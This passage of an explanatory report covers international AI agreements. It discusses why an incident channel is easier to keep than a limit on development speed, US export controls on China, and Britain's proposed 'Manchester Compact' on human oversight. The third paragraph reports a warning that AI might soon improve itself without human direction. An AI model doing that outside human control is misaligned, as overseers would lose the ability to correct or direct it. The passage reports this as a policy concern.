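Barrett's model predicts that countries will keep an agreement like an incident channel, because it requires little of them and each side gains from hearing early about a dangerous failure on the other. A limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder to keep, because each country would gain by breaking it in secret. Amodei wants the US to keep its controls on exports to China while it negotiates. That may preserve the American lead, but it also gives China a reason to suspect that an agreement to slow down is meant to hold it back. Anthropic's smaller competitors have a similar suspicion about its proposals at home.

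Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

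After a parliamentary committee called in September for a British law on AI, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British rules may therefore have to wait until governments that disagree about much else settle on a text.
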